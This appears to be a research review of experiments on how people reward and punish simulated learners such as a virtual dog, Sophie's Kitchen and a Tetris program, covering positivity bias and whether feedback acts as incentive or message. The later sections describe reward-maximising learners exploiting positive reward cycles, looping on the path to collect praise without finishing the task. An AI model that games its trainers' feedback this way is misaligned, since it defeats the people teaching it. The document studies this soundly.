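# How people give reward when they teach a computational learner: evidence from controlled experiments

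## What are these experiments, and why is the pupil a computer program?

Since the early 2000s, psychologists and computer scientists have studied how people teach with reward and punishment by having them train a computer program. The program appears on screen as a dog, a child, a robot or the player of a game, and the participant tries to teach it a behaviour by responding to what it does.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) ran one of the simplest of these experiments in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*. The participant sees nine tiles, three by three. A path leads up the left side and along the top to a house in the upper right corner, and the other four tiles are garden. Participants know throughout that each dog should learn to reach the house by the path and keep out of the garden. In each trial, a dog takes three seconds to turn and walk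 from one tile to the next. The participant then drags a slider. One end stands for "a mild but uncomfortable shock" and the other for a few treats, with scolding, doing nothing and praise in between. The next trial starts only after a response and shows a new dog, in another colour, taking a different step. After 24 trials, the participant has judged every step a dog could take.

The participant is the teacher and the dog is the learner. Shocks, scoldings, praise and treats are all evaluative feedback, meaning reward or punishment in response to what the learner does. In this version the dogs don't learn, since each one takes a single step and disappears. In other versions, a real learning program controls the dog.

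### Reinforcement learning in brief

Most of the experiments use terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of computer science that studies programs that learn by trial and error which actions bring reward. The tile the dog stands on is its state. A step up, down, left or right is an action. A policy is the learner's rule for choosing an action in each state, and the target policy is the behaviour the teacher wants it to learn. A dog that follows the target policy from the bottom left tile goes up twice, then right twice into the house.

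A reward is a number that follows an action. Ho and colleagues coded the shock as −1, the treats as +1 and doing nothing as 0; researchers often call both positive and negative numbers rewards. Value is the total reward the learner can expect from some point onwards. To add up rewards that arrive at different times, the learner uses a discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later reward counts relative to immediate reward. With a discount factor of 0.9, a treat worth 1 counts as 0.9 if it comes one step later and 0.81 if two steps later. If the dog gets its only treat on entering the house, the first of the four steps has a value of about 0.73. With a discount factor of 0.1 that value is 0.001, and with a discount factor of 0 the learner considers only the immediate reward.

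Q-learning, a standard algorithm in these studies, keeps an estimated value for every pairing of a state with an action. After each step, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way towards the sum of the reward just received and the discounted value of the best action in the next state. The learning rate sets how far the estimate moves. If the estimate and the next state's value are both 0, a reward of 1 raises the estimate to 0.9 at a learning rate of 0.9, but only to 0.1 at a learning rate of 0.1. The learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but experimenters often add a small chance of choosing another so that it also tries actions it would otherwise miss.

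In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a fixed reward rule. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) defines the teaching problem as one in which a person with a target policy in mind instead gives numerical feedback as the learner acts. This feedback may not behave like reward in the technical sense, and Ho and colleagues designed their virtual-dog experiments to find out whether it does.

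### The case for an artificial pupil

Engineers had reason to run such studies because they wanted machines that people without programming skills could train. In *How Humans Teach Agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) proposed also using computational learners as a research instrument for the behavioural sciences.

Knox and colleagues argue that a program suits these experiments better than a human actor. To test whether a pupil who performs badly gets more attention from the teacher, an actor would have to perform badly on cue and in the same way for dozens of teachers. If the experimenter also wants to measure how well the teaching works, the actor has to learn in earnest at the same time, and the effort of sticking to the assigned behaviour would probably interfere with the learning. A program picks its moves by rule, which takes no capacity away from the part that learns. Knox and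 colleagues also consider it untenable to use children as misbehaving confederates in a randomised trial.

A program also leaves a complete record. In a study by Knox and colleagues, participants taught a program to play Tetris, and the researchers saved each learner after every 80 moves. They later switched learning off and had each saved version play 20 games. The resulting curve showed how good the teaching had been up to each point, separate from how the learner happened to be playing at the time. This can't be done with a child, who would keep learning during the tests and bring that learning to the rest of the lesson.

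Knowing a pupil's learning rule exactly also let later researchers calculate how feedback would affect it. Chuang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Using Machine Teaching to Investigate Human Assumptions when Teaching Reinforcement Learners*, calculated the feedback strategy that reaches the target policy in the fewest steps, so that they could compare human teachers with it. Ho and colleagues calculated what a reward-maximising learner, which tries to collect as much positive feedback as possible, would do if it received each participant's 24 responses. Neither calculation is possible for a real dog, because nobody can write down exactly how it learns.

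A drawback of using a program is that people probably behave more naturally towards a human actor, as Knox and colleagues concede, though they add that an actor who follows a script is not a fully natural partner either. They reviewed earlier studies that had put participants opposite both humans and robots, and concluded that the two were not fully interchangeable as social partners. In one of these studies, people conversed with a human, a robot secretly controlled by a person, or a robot they knew was remote-controlled, and the researchers recorded which way they looked when they broke eye contact after a question. The comparison was inconclusive, which the researchers attributed to high variance and a small sample. In another study, participants watched videos of a human assistant and a robot assistant and rated both. Nationality had the same effect on ratings of each, with Chinese participants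 giving both higher trust ratings than American participants did. Prompting participants to regard the assistant as one of their own group, however, did not have the same effect on ratings of the human and the robot.

Knox and colleagues observed that, across the studies, robots and humans usually differed in whether an effect reached statistical significance and rarely produced significant effects in opposite directions. This is limited reassurance, because in small samples an effect can easily reach significance with one partner and miss it with the other by chance. The pattern therefore fits moderate real differences as well as close agreement. The review also covered robots as conversation partners and assistants, not as pupils.

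### Four ways to control the learner

Researchers have controlled the learner in four main ways, and some experiments combine two of them.

**A scripted learner** performs actions that the experimenter has fixed in advance, while the teacher believes that the feedback has an effect. Ho and colleagues had participants train one dog over eight "game days". The dog's error rate was 100% on the first two days, 45% on the third, 10% on the fourth and fifth, and zero on the sixth and seventh. On the eighth day it walked a loop that the researchers had chosen. The researchers drew the dog's steps at random once, using those error rates, and showed every participant the same steps. Participants seem to have believed that the dog was responding to them. When they rated its responsiveness afterwards on a scale from 1 to 5, nobody chose the lowest rating, and the mean was 3.45.

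When the learner follows a script, all teachers see the same behaviour, so differences in feedback must come from the teachers. If a teacher praises a step on day three but gives no feedback for the same step on day seven, the obvious explanation is the learner's history, though boredom is another. But feedback doesn't change what a scripted learner does, so these experiments can't show whether the feedback would have taught anything, or what teachers do when their own feedback makes a lesson go wrong. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their improving dog tests how people teach when everything goes to plan.

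**A live algorithm with chosen settings** lets the teacher's feedback change the pupil's behaviour again. In the next set of experiments by Ho and colleagues, each with 180 participants, the dog ran one of six learning programs in the participant's browser. Four were reward-maximising learners, and two were action-signalling learners, which treat feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher considers correct. The researchers first tested the settings with 1,000 simulated teachers for each program and feedback strategy, to make sure every learner could be taught within the ten game days. Otherwise, human teachers might have failed only because the task was impossible. Chuang and colleagues used the same kind of design to vary the learning rate and discount factor of a Q-learner. They reasoned that people, who do not know the settings, will do best with the learner closest to what they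 already assume about how pupils learn.

A live learner can therefore show which learning rules suit human feedback, and whether teachers adapt when a pupil exploits their rewards. But it also makes teachers harder to compare. If one teacher happens to reward the first correct step, the dog repeats it and the teacher soon has little left to punish, whereas if another hesitates, the dog wanders into the garden. The two end up giving very different feedback, and most of that difference may come from a small difference at the start or from luck. In the task of Chuang and colleagues, which has four tiles in a row and a door at one end, a participant who punished every step could by luck end up with a correctly trained dog after four steps. The researchers excluded 203 of 2,247 dogs, about 9%, because they had learned the task in fewer steps than the best possible teaching needs.

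Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Can You See How I Learn*, raise a different objection to live learners. A teacher's expectations shape the feedback, which in turn shapes the learner's behaviour, so it is hard to tell from the interaction what the teacher understood. Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026), in *Teaching is a Process*, argue that teachers in a live loop also adjust their feedback to compensate for the learner's flaws, so researchers see that compensation rather than how people would naturally teach. Both papers take the teacher out of the loop by using the same survey of 34 people, so they do not count as independent support for each other. Participants watched six video clips of two simulated robots at early, middle and late stages of training, and after each clip they wrote down how they would help. Since no one gave the robots any feedback, the survey recorded only what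 people said they would do, and people do not always predict their own behaviour well.

**A learner that reacts to the teacher** changes its behaviour in response to how the person teaches, as well as through what it learns. Knox and colleagues built one for their Tetris task. Their program, TAMER, learns to predict how the teacher would rate each possible placement of a piece, and normally chooses the one with the highest predicted rating. The reactive version also tracked how often the teacher had recently given feedback, and tended to choose worse placements when that frequency fell. The measure gave heavy weight to the most recent turn. By its formula, one turn without feedback after a long unbroken run of feedback lowers the frequency from 1 to 0.2.

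Teachers of this program might give more feedback because it reacted to them or because it played badly more often. Knox and colleagues therefore added a yoked group, in which each learner used the feedback record of a matched teacher from the reactive group instead of its own teacher's. These learners also misbehaved, but at moments unrelated to what their own teacher was doing, so comparing the groups isolates the effect of the reaction. The matching is imperfect, though, because a "worse" placement depends on what each program has learned so far, and the two programs have learned from different people. Pairing also meant that when the researchers had to drop one participant, they dropped the partner too. The design provides little evidence about the quality of the teaching, because a program that plays badly reaches different board positions and learns from different examples. Its final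 skill reflects those examples as well as the feedback.

Some experiments **describe the same learner differently to different groups**, which varies the teacher's beliefs while the program stays the same. In another experiment by Knox and colleagues, 27 participants knew that the Tetris program was learning from them, while 30 believed that they were critiquing a recording. Ho and colleagues repeated one of their dog experiments with the learners drawn as preschool children. Because they ran it as a separate experiment, the comparison with the dogs is less secure than one between randomly assigned groups.

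This is the cleanest way to find out whether a belief about the pupil matters, provided that nothing else changes along with the description, but sometimes something else does. MacGlashan and colleagues told participants that their virtual dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at its task, but they also showed examples of each behaviour and then had the dog act differently for each group in the first two of three runs. The third run was identical for everybody, so the experiment tests whether the dog's past affects feedback on the same step, but it cannot separate the effect of what people had heard about the dog from the effect of what they had seen it do. A null result is also hard to interpret when the learner is live. Knox and colleagues point out that if two groups end up with equally good learners, either the description did not change the feedback much or the program was robust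 to the change.

### Limits that all four designs share

The worlds in these experiments are tiny. Ho and colleagues used nine tiles, and Chuang and colleagues used four. Tetris is the most complicated of these tasks, but even there the program evaluated each placement using 46 numerical features, and the teacher had plenty of time to respond before the next one. Experimenters chose small worlds deliberately, because they can test every possible step only in a small world. But the teacher can also see the whole task at once and knows the right answer everywhere, which is rarely true of teaching elsewhere.

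The teachers are a narrow group too. Knox and colleagues recruited undergraduates in Texas. Most other researchers recruited through online marketplaces such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where Ho and colleagues paid people a dollar or two per session. Some workers barely take part. Chuang and colleagues excluded 12 people who chose "do nothing" on at least 36 steps.

Everyone involved also knows that the pupil is not real, so they know that a shock hurts no animal and a treat uses up no food. Ho and colleagues leave any burden on the teacher out of their formal models and defer it to future work. People may well give both shocks and treats more freely on a slider than they would to a real dog, but none of these four designs can measure the difference.

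Finally, the experimenter usually gives the teacher only a slider or a few buttons. Knox and colleagues describe a 2011 study by Kaochar and colleagues in which people thought they were teaching a program, but a hidden person controlled it. The teachers could give feedback, demonstrate, provide examples of concepts or test the pupil's skill. No one taught by feedback alone. Of the teachers, 82% used feedback, and all but two of these gave it only after some other kind of teaching. Experiments that allow only reward and punishment therefore isolate a method that people tend to use as a supplement when they have a choice.

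### From Cobot to the present

This work began outside the laboratory, under uncontrolled conditions, when Isbell, Shelton and colleagues (2001), in *A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent*, let users of an online chat community reward and punish a resident program called Cobot. In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) studied the teacher, using Sophie's Kitchen, an experimental platform in which a person trains a simulated robot by reward. Knox and Stone published TAMER in 2009, and the 2012 Tetris experiments followed, with random assignment, control groups and an explicit argument for the method.

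Psychologists then took it up. Ho and colleagues presented their first virtual-dog data at conferences in 2015 and published the full series in 2019. Between those dates, MacGlashan and colleagues published their experiment as the basis for a new learning algorithm. Chuang and colleagues published their study of learner settings in 2020. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extended TAMER to teachers' facial expressions.

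By then much of the work on human feedback had moved away from experiments on the teacher. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on how people give feedback to learning programs. They found that asking a person to pick the better of two outputs had become so common that many researchers treat it as synonymous with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). RLHF is the technique of fitting a reward function to people's judgements and training a model on it. Experiments on the teacher have continued on a smaller scale, and the latest include the observation studies of 2025 and 2026. Larger environments have also become easier to use in experiments. Carvalho, Goddla and colleagues (2025), in *NiceWebRL*, released software that puts standard reinforcement-learning environments online for human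 participants, including a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. Their first two demonstrations use people as players and partners, but not yet as teachers.

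## Do people reward more than they punish?

People usually give a live learner more reward than punishment when they teach it. Engineers of earlier trainable robots and game characters had treated a person's reward as interchangeable with a reward from the environment. Thomaz and colleagues tested that assumption with Sophie's Kitchen, and much of the discussion of this positivity bias goes back to their work. They found that people tended to give more praise than punishment, used reward to steer what the robot would do next, and changed how they taught as they worked out how it learned.

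### Teaching a robot to bake

The game shows a simulated robot called Sophie in a kitchen, with a shelf, a table and an oven around it. Flour, eggs, a spoon, a bowl and a baking tray start on the shelf. The robot can turn left or right, pick up an object, put it down or use it on another object. It can hold only one object at a time. To bake a cake, it has to put flour and eggs in the bowl, stir them with the spoon, transfer the batter to the tray and put the tray in the oven. Thomaz's doctoral thesis, *Socially Guided Machine Learning* (2006), lists one successful sequence of 28 actions. The kitchen has about 10,000 possible states, far too many for a teacher to judge every step the way one could in the nine-tile garden.

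A Q-learning program controls the robot, with a learning rate of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.75. The teacher gives feedback by dragging the mouse up to fill a bar with green for a positive message, or down to fill it with red for a negative one. Releasing the button sends a number between −1 and 1. The robot keeps acting in the meantime, so the teacher can also give no feedback on an action. The program also applies a penalty of 0.04 in every state except the goal, and a penalty of 1 for a disaster such as putting the eggs in the oven, after which the robot starts again.

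Eighteen people played for as long as they thought necessary. The researchers then tested the robot on its own and paid each player between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake it finished. All but one player taught the robot the task.

On average, 69.8% of a player's rewards were positive. Most players already gave more positive than negative rewards in the first quarter of the session, well before the robot could bake. This counts against Thomaz and colleagues' first suspicion, that players gave more praise because the robot was improving. The sample was small and not quite representative of the general public, because players' mean rating of their own experience with machine learning was 3.7 out of 7, which the researchers considered above average.

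### Rewards for the next action

Many players used messages to tell the robot what to do next, even though the researchers had described every message as feedback. Players could attach a message to an object by clicking on it. The software logged this attachment, but the learning program did not use it. If players had used these messages as ordinary reward, they would have attached them to the object the robot had just used. Eight players did so less than half the time.

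The clearest case is when the robot faces the shelf and the bowl or tray is still on it, empty. The robot has not yet done anything useful with either object, so a positive message about one of them only makes sense as a request to pick it up. Fifteen of the 18 players sent at least one such message. The option to click on an object may have encouraged these messages, so the figure may not apply to an interface with only a plain slider.

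Feedback about the future can also be negative. *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended* gives the examples of a child and a dog that get strong negative feedback for what they seem about to do. It describes a version of TAMER, the program from the Tetris experiments, that learns from feedback on intended as well as past actions, so a person can warn a robot before it causes a disaster. The researchers used this version to teach a wheeled humanoid robot called Nexi to navigate.

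Thomaz gave teachers a separate way to guide the robot. In her modified kitchen, they can right-click an object to mark it with a yellow square. The robot waits 1.5 seconds before each action, and if an object is marked, it picks at random among the actions that involve that object. Thomaz first trained 20 robots herself, half of them with guidance, and rewarded or punished every action in both conditions. The robots needed an average of 93 actions to learn a simplified version of the task with guidance, and 152 without it. Guidance made a larger difference when ordinary players taught the robot, reducing the number of actions from 816 to 368.

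Guidance gives the robot information it would otherwise have to discover by trial and error, so some improvement is unsurprising. The result shows that untrained people can steer a learner well when they have a suitable way to do it. It doesn't show whether their rewards also became easier to learn from once people no longer had to use them to give instructions as well.

### Teachers who revise their picture of the learner

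Many players tried object-specific messages early on and later gave them up. Several said in interviews that they did not seem to work, and they were right, because the program treated these messages like any other reward.

Players gave 0.77 rewards per action on average, and this ratio rose over the first three quarters of the session. Thomaz and colleagues had expected it to fall, because Isbell and colleagues had seen people's feedback to Cobot, the chat-community program, decline over time. Players explained that they gave more reward once they realised it was helping. Many also said the robot improved in jumps, which fits Q-learning, because the robot's progress often becomes visible only after it fails and starts again. However, the players' timing did not suit the algorithm, which benefits more from early rewards than from late ones.

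The rise could also have occurred without any change in how the players thought about the robot. If people comment more readily on good actions than on bad ones, they will comment more often as the robot improves.

### A different response to punishment

Thomaz argues that negative feedback means both that the last action was wrong and that the learner should now do something about the situation it is in. An ordinary Q-learner uses only the first meaning. It lowers its estimate of the action's value, and the teacher sees no effect until the learner returns to the same state.

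She tried two ways of using the second message. Leonardo, a physical humanoid robot, learned tasks such as switching on a set of buttons. If the teacher said "Not quite" after a demonstration, the robot waited for the teacher to lead it through the missing steps, then stored the completed sequence as a new example. In Sophie's Kitchen, the robot instead reversed its last action, where possible, after any feedback below −0.25. It put down an object it had just picked up or turned back the way it had come, but it could not undo the use of one object on another.

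Thomaz compared this undo response with the standard program in an online study of 97 players. The averages below come from that study and from her comparison of ordinary players with and without guidance.

| Average per player | Feedback only | Feedback and guidance | Standard response | Undo response |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Failed trials | 18.9 | 11.8 | 6.9 | 4.4 |
| Failed trials before first success | 18.7 | 11.0 | 6.4 | 3.9 |
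| Total actions | 816 | 368 | 256 | 224 |
| Different states visited | 124 | 63 | 48 | 42 |

The online version offered the robot at most five actions at a time, so the guidance and undo studies cannot be compared with each other. Within each study, every difference was statistically significant except the difference in total actions between the standard and undo responses (p = 0.095).

Turning back after a mistake might well help an exploring robot regardless of what the teacher meant by the red bar, because it keeps the robot close to states it has already visited. The undo study is therefore better evidence for the design than for Thomaz's account of what people mean by punishment.

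### Why so much praise?

Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people treat the robot as a social being that needs encouragement, and may feel bad about punishing it. Some players said in interviews that they thought the robot would learn better from positive feedback. That motive is slightly different because it doesn't require any feeling for the robot.

To test the idea, the researchers planned a version in which players could send general encouragement, such as "Doing good Sophie!", separately from feedback on an action. If encouragement explains the bias, the share of praise in the remaining feedback should fall. Thomaz and Breazeal explain in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, an article with the same main title as the thesis, that the program would initially treat both as ordinary reward. Adding the channel would therefore not change how the robot learned from players.

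People would also give mostly praise if the robot were mostly right. The MIT Media Lab's own summary page, *Sophie’s Kitchen*, describes the positive bias as "aggregated across all situations", so the total depends on what the robot did as well as on how people judged it. The figures from the first quarter are evidence against this explanation, but they do not rule it out, because a robot that cannot yet bake a cake may still take many sensible steps.

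Thomaz's guidance study gives a rough idea of how many of the robot's actions deserved praise. She counted a state as good if it lay on a route to the finished cake that was at most 25% longer than the shortest. Even without guidance, the robot spent 60.3% of its time in good states. If the same was true in the first experiment, an impartial teacher might have given about 60% positive feedback, which would leave a bias of about 10 percentage points instead of 20. This is a loose inference, because a robot can take a bad action in a good state and the figure covers whole sessions. A researcher could test it directly by sorting the actions in the game's logs into helpful and unhelpful ones, then comparing how often each kind drew praise.

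**The interface** could also favour praise. Dragging the mouse up is as easy as dragging it down, but players may have found punishment less satisfying. Neither message has an immediate effect, so someone who punishes the robot and sees it carry on may conclude that it is ignoring them. Thomaz and colleagues therefore hoped that the undo response would even out the two kinds of feedback. The learning results in the thesis do not show whether it did. That would require comparing the share of negative messages with and without the undo response.

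Players could also give no feedback. If they tended to stay silent after poor or mediocre actions, the 69.8% overstates how favourably they judged the robot. Players gave 0.77 rewards per action, so if nobody rewarded the same action twice, only about 54% of actions received positive feedback. An experiment that required a response to every action could show how much silence affects the result.

Guidance may also have inflated the count of positive messages. A player who clicks on the bowl and drags upwards to make the robot pick it up adds a positive message without praising anything the robot has done. Comparing the share of positive messages with and without a separate guidance button would show how much of the bias comes from such requests.

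### When every action appears once

Ho and colleagues found no overall surplus of reward in their first virtual-dog experiment, in which 39 people judged each of the 24 possible steps once. On a scale from −1 to 1, the mean feedback was −0.03, which was not significantly different from zero (p = 0.21), and the median was 0. For comparison, if 69.8% of messages were positive and every message was at full strength, the mean would be about +0.4.

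Participants usually moved the slider. Only 10.5% of responses lay within 0.05 of the starting point, "doing nothing", and participants used the full range in both directions. The reported spread implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.07 to +0.02. This calculation treats all 936 responses as independent, so the interval would be wider if some participants were consistently more generous than others, but a bias as large as the one in the kitchen task would still be easy to detect.

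The fixed set of actions may explain the difference. This is an inference, because Ho and colleagues designed the experiment to answer another question. Of the 24 steps, 12 end on the path or at the house and 12 end in the garden, so a teacher who rewards the first kind and punishes the second with equal strength will average zero. In the kitchen, by contrast, the robot took more praiseworthy actions as it learned, so its teacher had more to reward.

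Other differences could matter too. Each dog appeared only once, so participants had no individual pupil to keep motivated. They also had to respond to every step, and the researchers had told them to treat the scale as balanced. An experiment would have to change these conditions one at a time to show which removes the surplus of reward.

Whether a mean of zero shows that people judged impartially depends on what they considered correct. A stricter teacher might reward only steps forwards along the path and steps out of the garden. That teacher would reward 8 of the 24 steps and punish the other 16, for a mean of about −0.33 if rewards and punishments were equally strong. By that standard, the participants in this experiment were lenient on average.

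### Does the bias replicate?

Other studies of live teaching support the finding from Sophie's Kitchen. According to *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Knox and Stone later confirmed the bias. *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)* (2025) reviews earlier tests of TAMER in which participants gave more positive than negative feedback overall, and the imbalance grew as the learner improved. That growth would be expected if people mostly praise good behaviour, but good behaviour cannot explain all the positive feedback. In one Tetris task, 17% of participants kept giving positive feedback to a program that was playing terribly.

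*Prosody as a Teaching Signal for Agent Learning* (2024) studied 14 people who gave a learner spoken feedback. As a group, they gave significantly more positive than negative feedback, but the difference was significant for only five of them individually. The other nine may have had no such tendency, or may have given too few responses for the test to detect it. Participants also spoke louder and with more energy when their feedback was negative. If louder feedback is stronger feedback, counting responses overstates how much more they rewarded than punished.

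People therefore give more praise than punishment in live teaching too. The evidence that they have a fixed tendency to judge too kindly is much weaker, because whether they praise or punish a behaviour can depend on how the learner behaved before. MacGlashan and colleagues found that people gave slightly positive feedback on average to a dog that had previously behaved badly, but negative feedback for the same behaviour if the dog had previously been "alright".

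Much of the literature nevertheless treats the bias toward reward as established. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), a survey, cites five works for it and discusses the case for leaving out positive feedback altogether, so that a learner cannot collect surplus reward instead of finishing its task. Most of the systems in the survey already learn from negative signals alone. They detect the brain's response to an error and treat its absence as approval or as no feedback. The survey leaves open whether a true positive signal would help them learn better. It also notes that people use praise and punishment differently, so a system without praise limits what a teacher can express.

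Advice about which action to take might avoid a positive bias, but *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2020 that researchers had not yet tested this.

Metz and colleagues expect the same bias towards positive feedback when people rate outputs for RLHF. They propose having people rate examples whose quality the researchers already know, then using the gap between the ratings and the known quality to correct later ratings. This would distinguish generous rating from good behaviour, since either can raise the share of positive feedback. But if a teacher's generosity depends on how the learner has been behaving, as in the experiment by MacGlashan and colleagues, a correction that fits the start of training may be wrong by the end.

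## Is reward meant as an incentive or as a message?

Generous praise does little harm if the learner takes each piece of praise to mean that a step was right. But it can ruin the lesson if the learner tries to collect as much praise as possible, because the learner may be able to keep collecting it without ever finishing the task. The effect of surplus praise in live teaching therefore depends on what people mean by a reward and how the learner uses it.

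Ho and colleagues compared two hypotheses in their 2019 experiments. If feedback is an incentive, a dog owner gives a treat so that the dog will repeat an action to get another one. If feedback is a message, the owner expects the dog to work out from the treat that the action was correct. Their example is a two-year-old called Alex, whose parents give him candy for using the toilet. He could conclude that using the toilet is a good way to get candy, or that it must be correct because his parents reward it. The incentive view is older. It grew out of research on animal conditioning, and psychologists later applied it to parenting.

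### Two ways to learn from a treat

Ho and colleagues wrote formulas for two learners, one matching each hypothesis, rather than for the people who teach them. The test is whether the feedback people actually give would work on one learner, the other or both.

The reward-maximising learner adds feedback up. If f₀ is the feedback on the present action, and f₁, f₂ and so on are the feedback on the actions that follow, the value of taking action a in state s is

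Q(s, a) = f₀ + γf₁ + γ²f₂ + …

where γ is the discount factor and the learner makes the best choices it can after the first step. In each state it takes the action with the highest Q.

The action-signalling learner uses feedback as evidence about the target policy, written π*. It starts with a probability for every policy the teacher might have in mind and revises these probabilities by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs on new evidence:

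P(π* | history) ∝ P(π*) × the product of P(f | s, a, π*) over all steps so far

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Each factor in the product is the probability that the teacher would give feedback f for that action if π* were the target. The learner then takes the action most likely to be correct.

In the live experiments, this factor was 1/(1 + e^(−2f)) if the action agreed with the policy being considered, and 1/(1 + e^(2f)) if it did not. On the bottom left tile of the garden, for example, the dog can only go up or right. If each is equally likely to be correct at first, a treat (f = 1) for going up raises the probability that up is correct from 50% to 88%, while praise (f = 0.5) raises it to 73% and a shock lowers it to 12%. Giving no feedback leaves it at 50%. A second treat raises it from 88% to 98%. Further treats add almost nothing, and they never give this learner an incentive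 to go back and repeat the step.

### Why the task needs a loop

When the task is a single choice, such as which of several levers to press, a learner that treats reward as an incentive and one that treats it as a message behave the same way. The first presses the lever to earn the reward, and the second presses it because it is correct. Most studies of reward learning use choices of this kind, usually between slot machines, so their results can't distinguish an incentive from a message. Distinguishing them requires a task in which the learner can return to an earlier position and earn the same reward again.

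A positive reward cycle is a loop of actions that returns the learner to its starting point with a net gain in reward. Ng, Harada and Russell described this problem in 1999 for reward rules that programmers write.

Suppose the dog stands on the last path tile, beside the house. Entering the house gives a reward of 1 and ends the day. Stepping back gives −0.25, and stepping forward again gives 0.5, so one trip back and forth returns the dog to the same tile with a net gain of 0.25. This feedback looks sensible to a person because it punishes steps away from the house and rewards steps toward it.

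If V is the value of repeating this trip forever, then V = −0.25 + 0.5γ + γ²V, which gives V = (0.5γ − 0.25)/(1 − γ²). The learner compares V with the reward of 1 it would get for entering.

| Discount factor | Looping forever | Entering the house | Reward-maximising learner |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | −0.25 | 1 | enters |
| 0.5 | 0.00 | 1 | enters |
| 0.8 | 0.42 | 1 | enters |
| 0.9 | 1.05 | 1 | loops |
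| 0.99 | 12.31 | 1 | loops |

An action-signalling learner with the same feedback concludes that stepping back is wrong and that stepping forward and entering are right, so it enters.

To stop the dog from looping, the teacher has to either cut the reward for stepping forward to below 0.25 or make the punishment for stepping back larger than 0.5. A bigger reward at the house isn't a practical fix. With a discount factor of 0.99, it would have to exceed 12.31, but the slider stops at 1. With a discount factor of 1, no finite reward is enough. A time limit doesn't work either, because the dog can still earn more by looping first and entering the house at the last moment.

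Ho and colleagues prove that fixed feedback can't teach the target policy to a reward-maximising learner if some loop is worth more to that learner than the target behaviour. A loop can have a net gain without meeting this condition. With a discount factor of 0.8, the loop beside the house still has a positive value, but entering the house is worth more, so the learner learns to enter. Feedback that contains a loop with a net gain would therefore mislead a far-sighted learner, meaning one with a discount factor close to 1, but might still teach a short-sighted one.

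### Loops in feedback on single steps

In experiment 1a, where 39 people judged each of the 24 possible steps, Ho and colleagues searched each person's responses for such loops. They did not want to assume that a treat makes up for a shock just because the two lie at opposite ends of a slider, so after the task they asked participants whether a dog would prefer certain sequences of feedback to nothing. Of the 39 participants, 35 said the dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to nothing, and 25 said the same of two scoldings and two praises. Participants disagreed most about one shock followed by one treat: 16 thought the dog would prefer this to nothing, 16 thought it would prefer nothing, and 7 saw no difference.

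The researchers then checked five loops for positive reward cycles. Three loops go back and forth between neighbouring path tiles, and counted if the participant had rewarded both steps. The other two pass through the garden, and counted only if the participant had said that a dog would prefer such a mixture of feedback, or a less favourable one, to nothing. On this measure, 36 of 39 participants produced at least one positive reward cycle.

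The numerical values of the responses show the same pattern. The longest loop goes up the path, right, down through two garden tiles and left to the start. A teacher who rewards every correct step and punishes every wrong one at full strength would give a total of 2 for this loop. Participants gave 1.20 on average. With a discount factor of 0.99, the feedback of 38 participants would have sent a reward-maximising learner round in a loop. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments*, an earlier analysis of the same experiment by Ho, Littman and colleagues, found only one participant whose feedback suited a reward-maximising learner.

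These participants never saw a dog take a second step, and the preference questions were about totals rather than what a dog might do to earn them. The experiment is therefore better evidence of how the feedback would affect a far-sighted learner than of what participants had in mind.

The slider might also have mixed two kinds of feedback, since shocks and treats are typical incentives, whereas scolding and praise are forms of speech. Experiment 1b split 80 new participants equally between a purely physical scale (shock, tap, nothing, rub and biscuit) and a purely verbal one that ran from harsh scolding to strong praise. With the physical scale, 36 of 40 people produced a positive reward cycle, compared with 35 of 40 with the verbal scale. The size of the feedback did not differ significantly either.

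This makes it unlikely that the words on the slider caused the original result. It is weaker evidence that people treat the two kinds of feedback in exactly the same way, because nearly everyone in both groups produced a loop, which left little room for a difference to show. The counts for loops through the garden were 27 and 22, but with only 40 people per group, that difference is too small to interpret.

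### Teaching a learner that exploits the loop

Experiments 3a, 3b and 3c, with 180 participants each, were live, so a teacher who had created a loop could watch the result and respond. Each of the ten game days ended when the learner reached the house or had taken ten steps. Five buttons replaced the slider. Participants believed that their bonus depended on how well the learner later performed alone, so they had a reason to change a failing strategy.

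Two of the four reward-maximising programs were Q-learners. The other two planned with a correct map of the garden, so a single new response could change their whole route. One program of each type started out neutral, and the other started out optimistic, with high estimates of the reward from steps it had not yet tried. Of the two action-signalling programs, one gave equal weight to all 2,592 policies, and the other was limited to the 398 that make sense if each tile is simply good, bad or neutral.

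The studies differed in only a few respects. In experiment 3a, the dog took a random step 20% of the time. Random steps help a program learn but make its progress harder to follow, so experiment 3b removed them. Experiment 3c restored them and replaced the dog with Alex, a muddy four-year-old who had to reach the bathroom along a wooden floor without stepping on the white carpet. The buttons ran from harsh scolding to high praise.

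Ho and colleagues had already shown by simulation that a teacher could train all six programs with a single strategy of rewarding arrival at the house, punishing steps backwards or into the garden, and giving nothing for progress along the path. A simulated teacher who also rewarded progress succeeded mainly with the action-signalling programs.

Human teachers got much the same results as this second simulated teacher. In all three studies they taught every type of learner to stay on the path, but only the action-signalling learners reliably learned to go inside. The reward-maximising learners instead walked about on the path and collected rewards. A day counted as a success if the learner finished in fewer than seven steps (the shortest route takes four). By that measure, teachers of action-signalling learners did significantly better in every study, and their advantage grew over the ten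 days.

In the two dog studies, teachers had less success with the planning programs than with the Q-learners, and less with optimistic programs than with neutral ones. Yet the planning and optimistic programs are better at maximising reward. When a Q-learner went into the house, it was often because it had not found the loop that would have earned it more reward.

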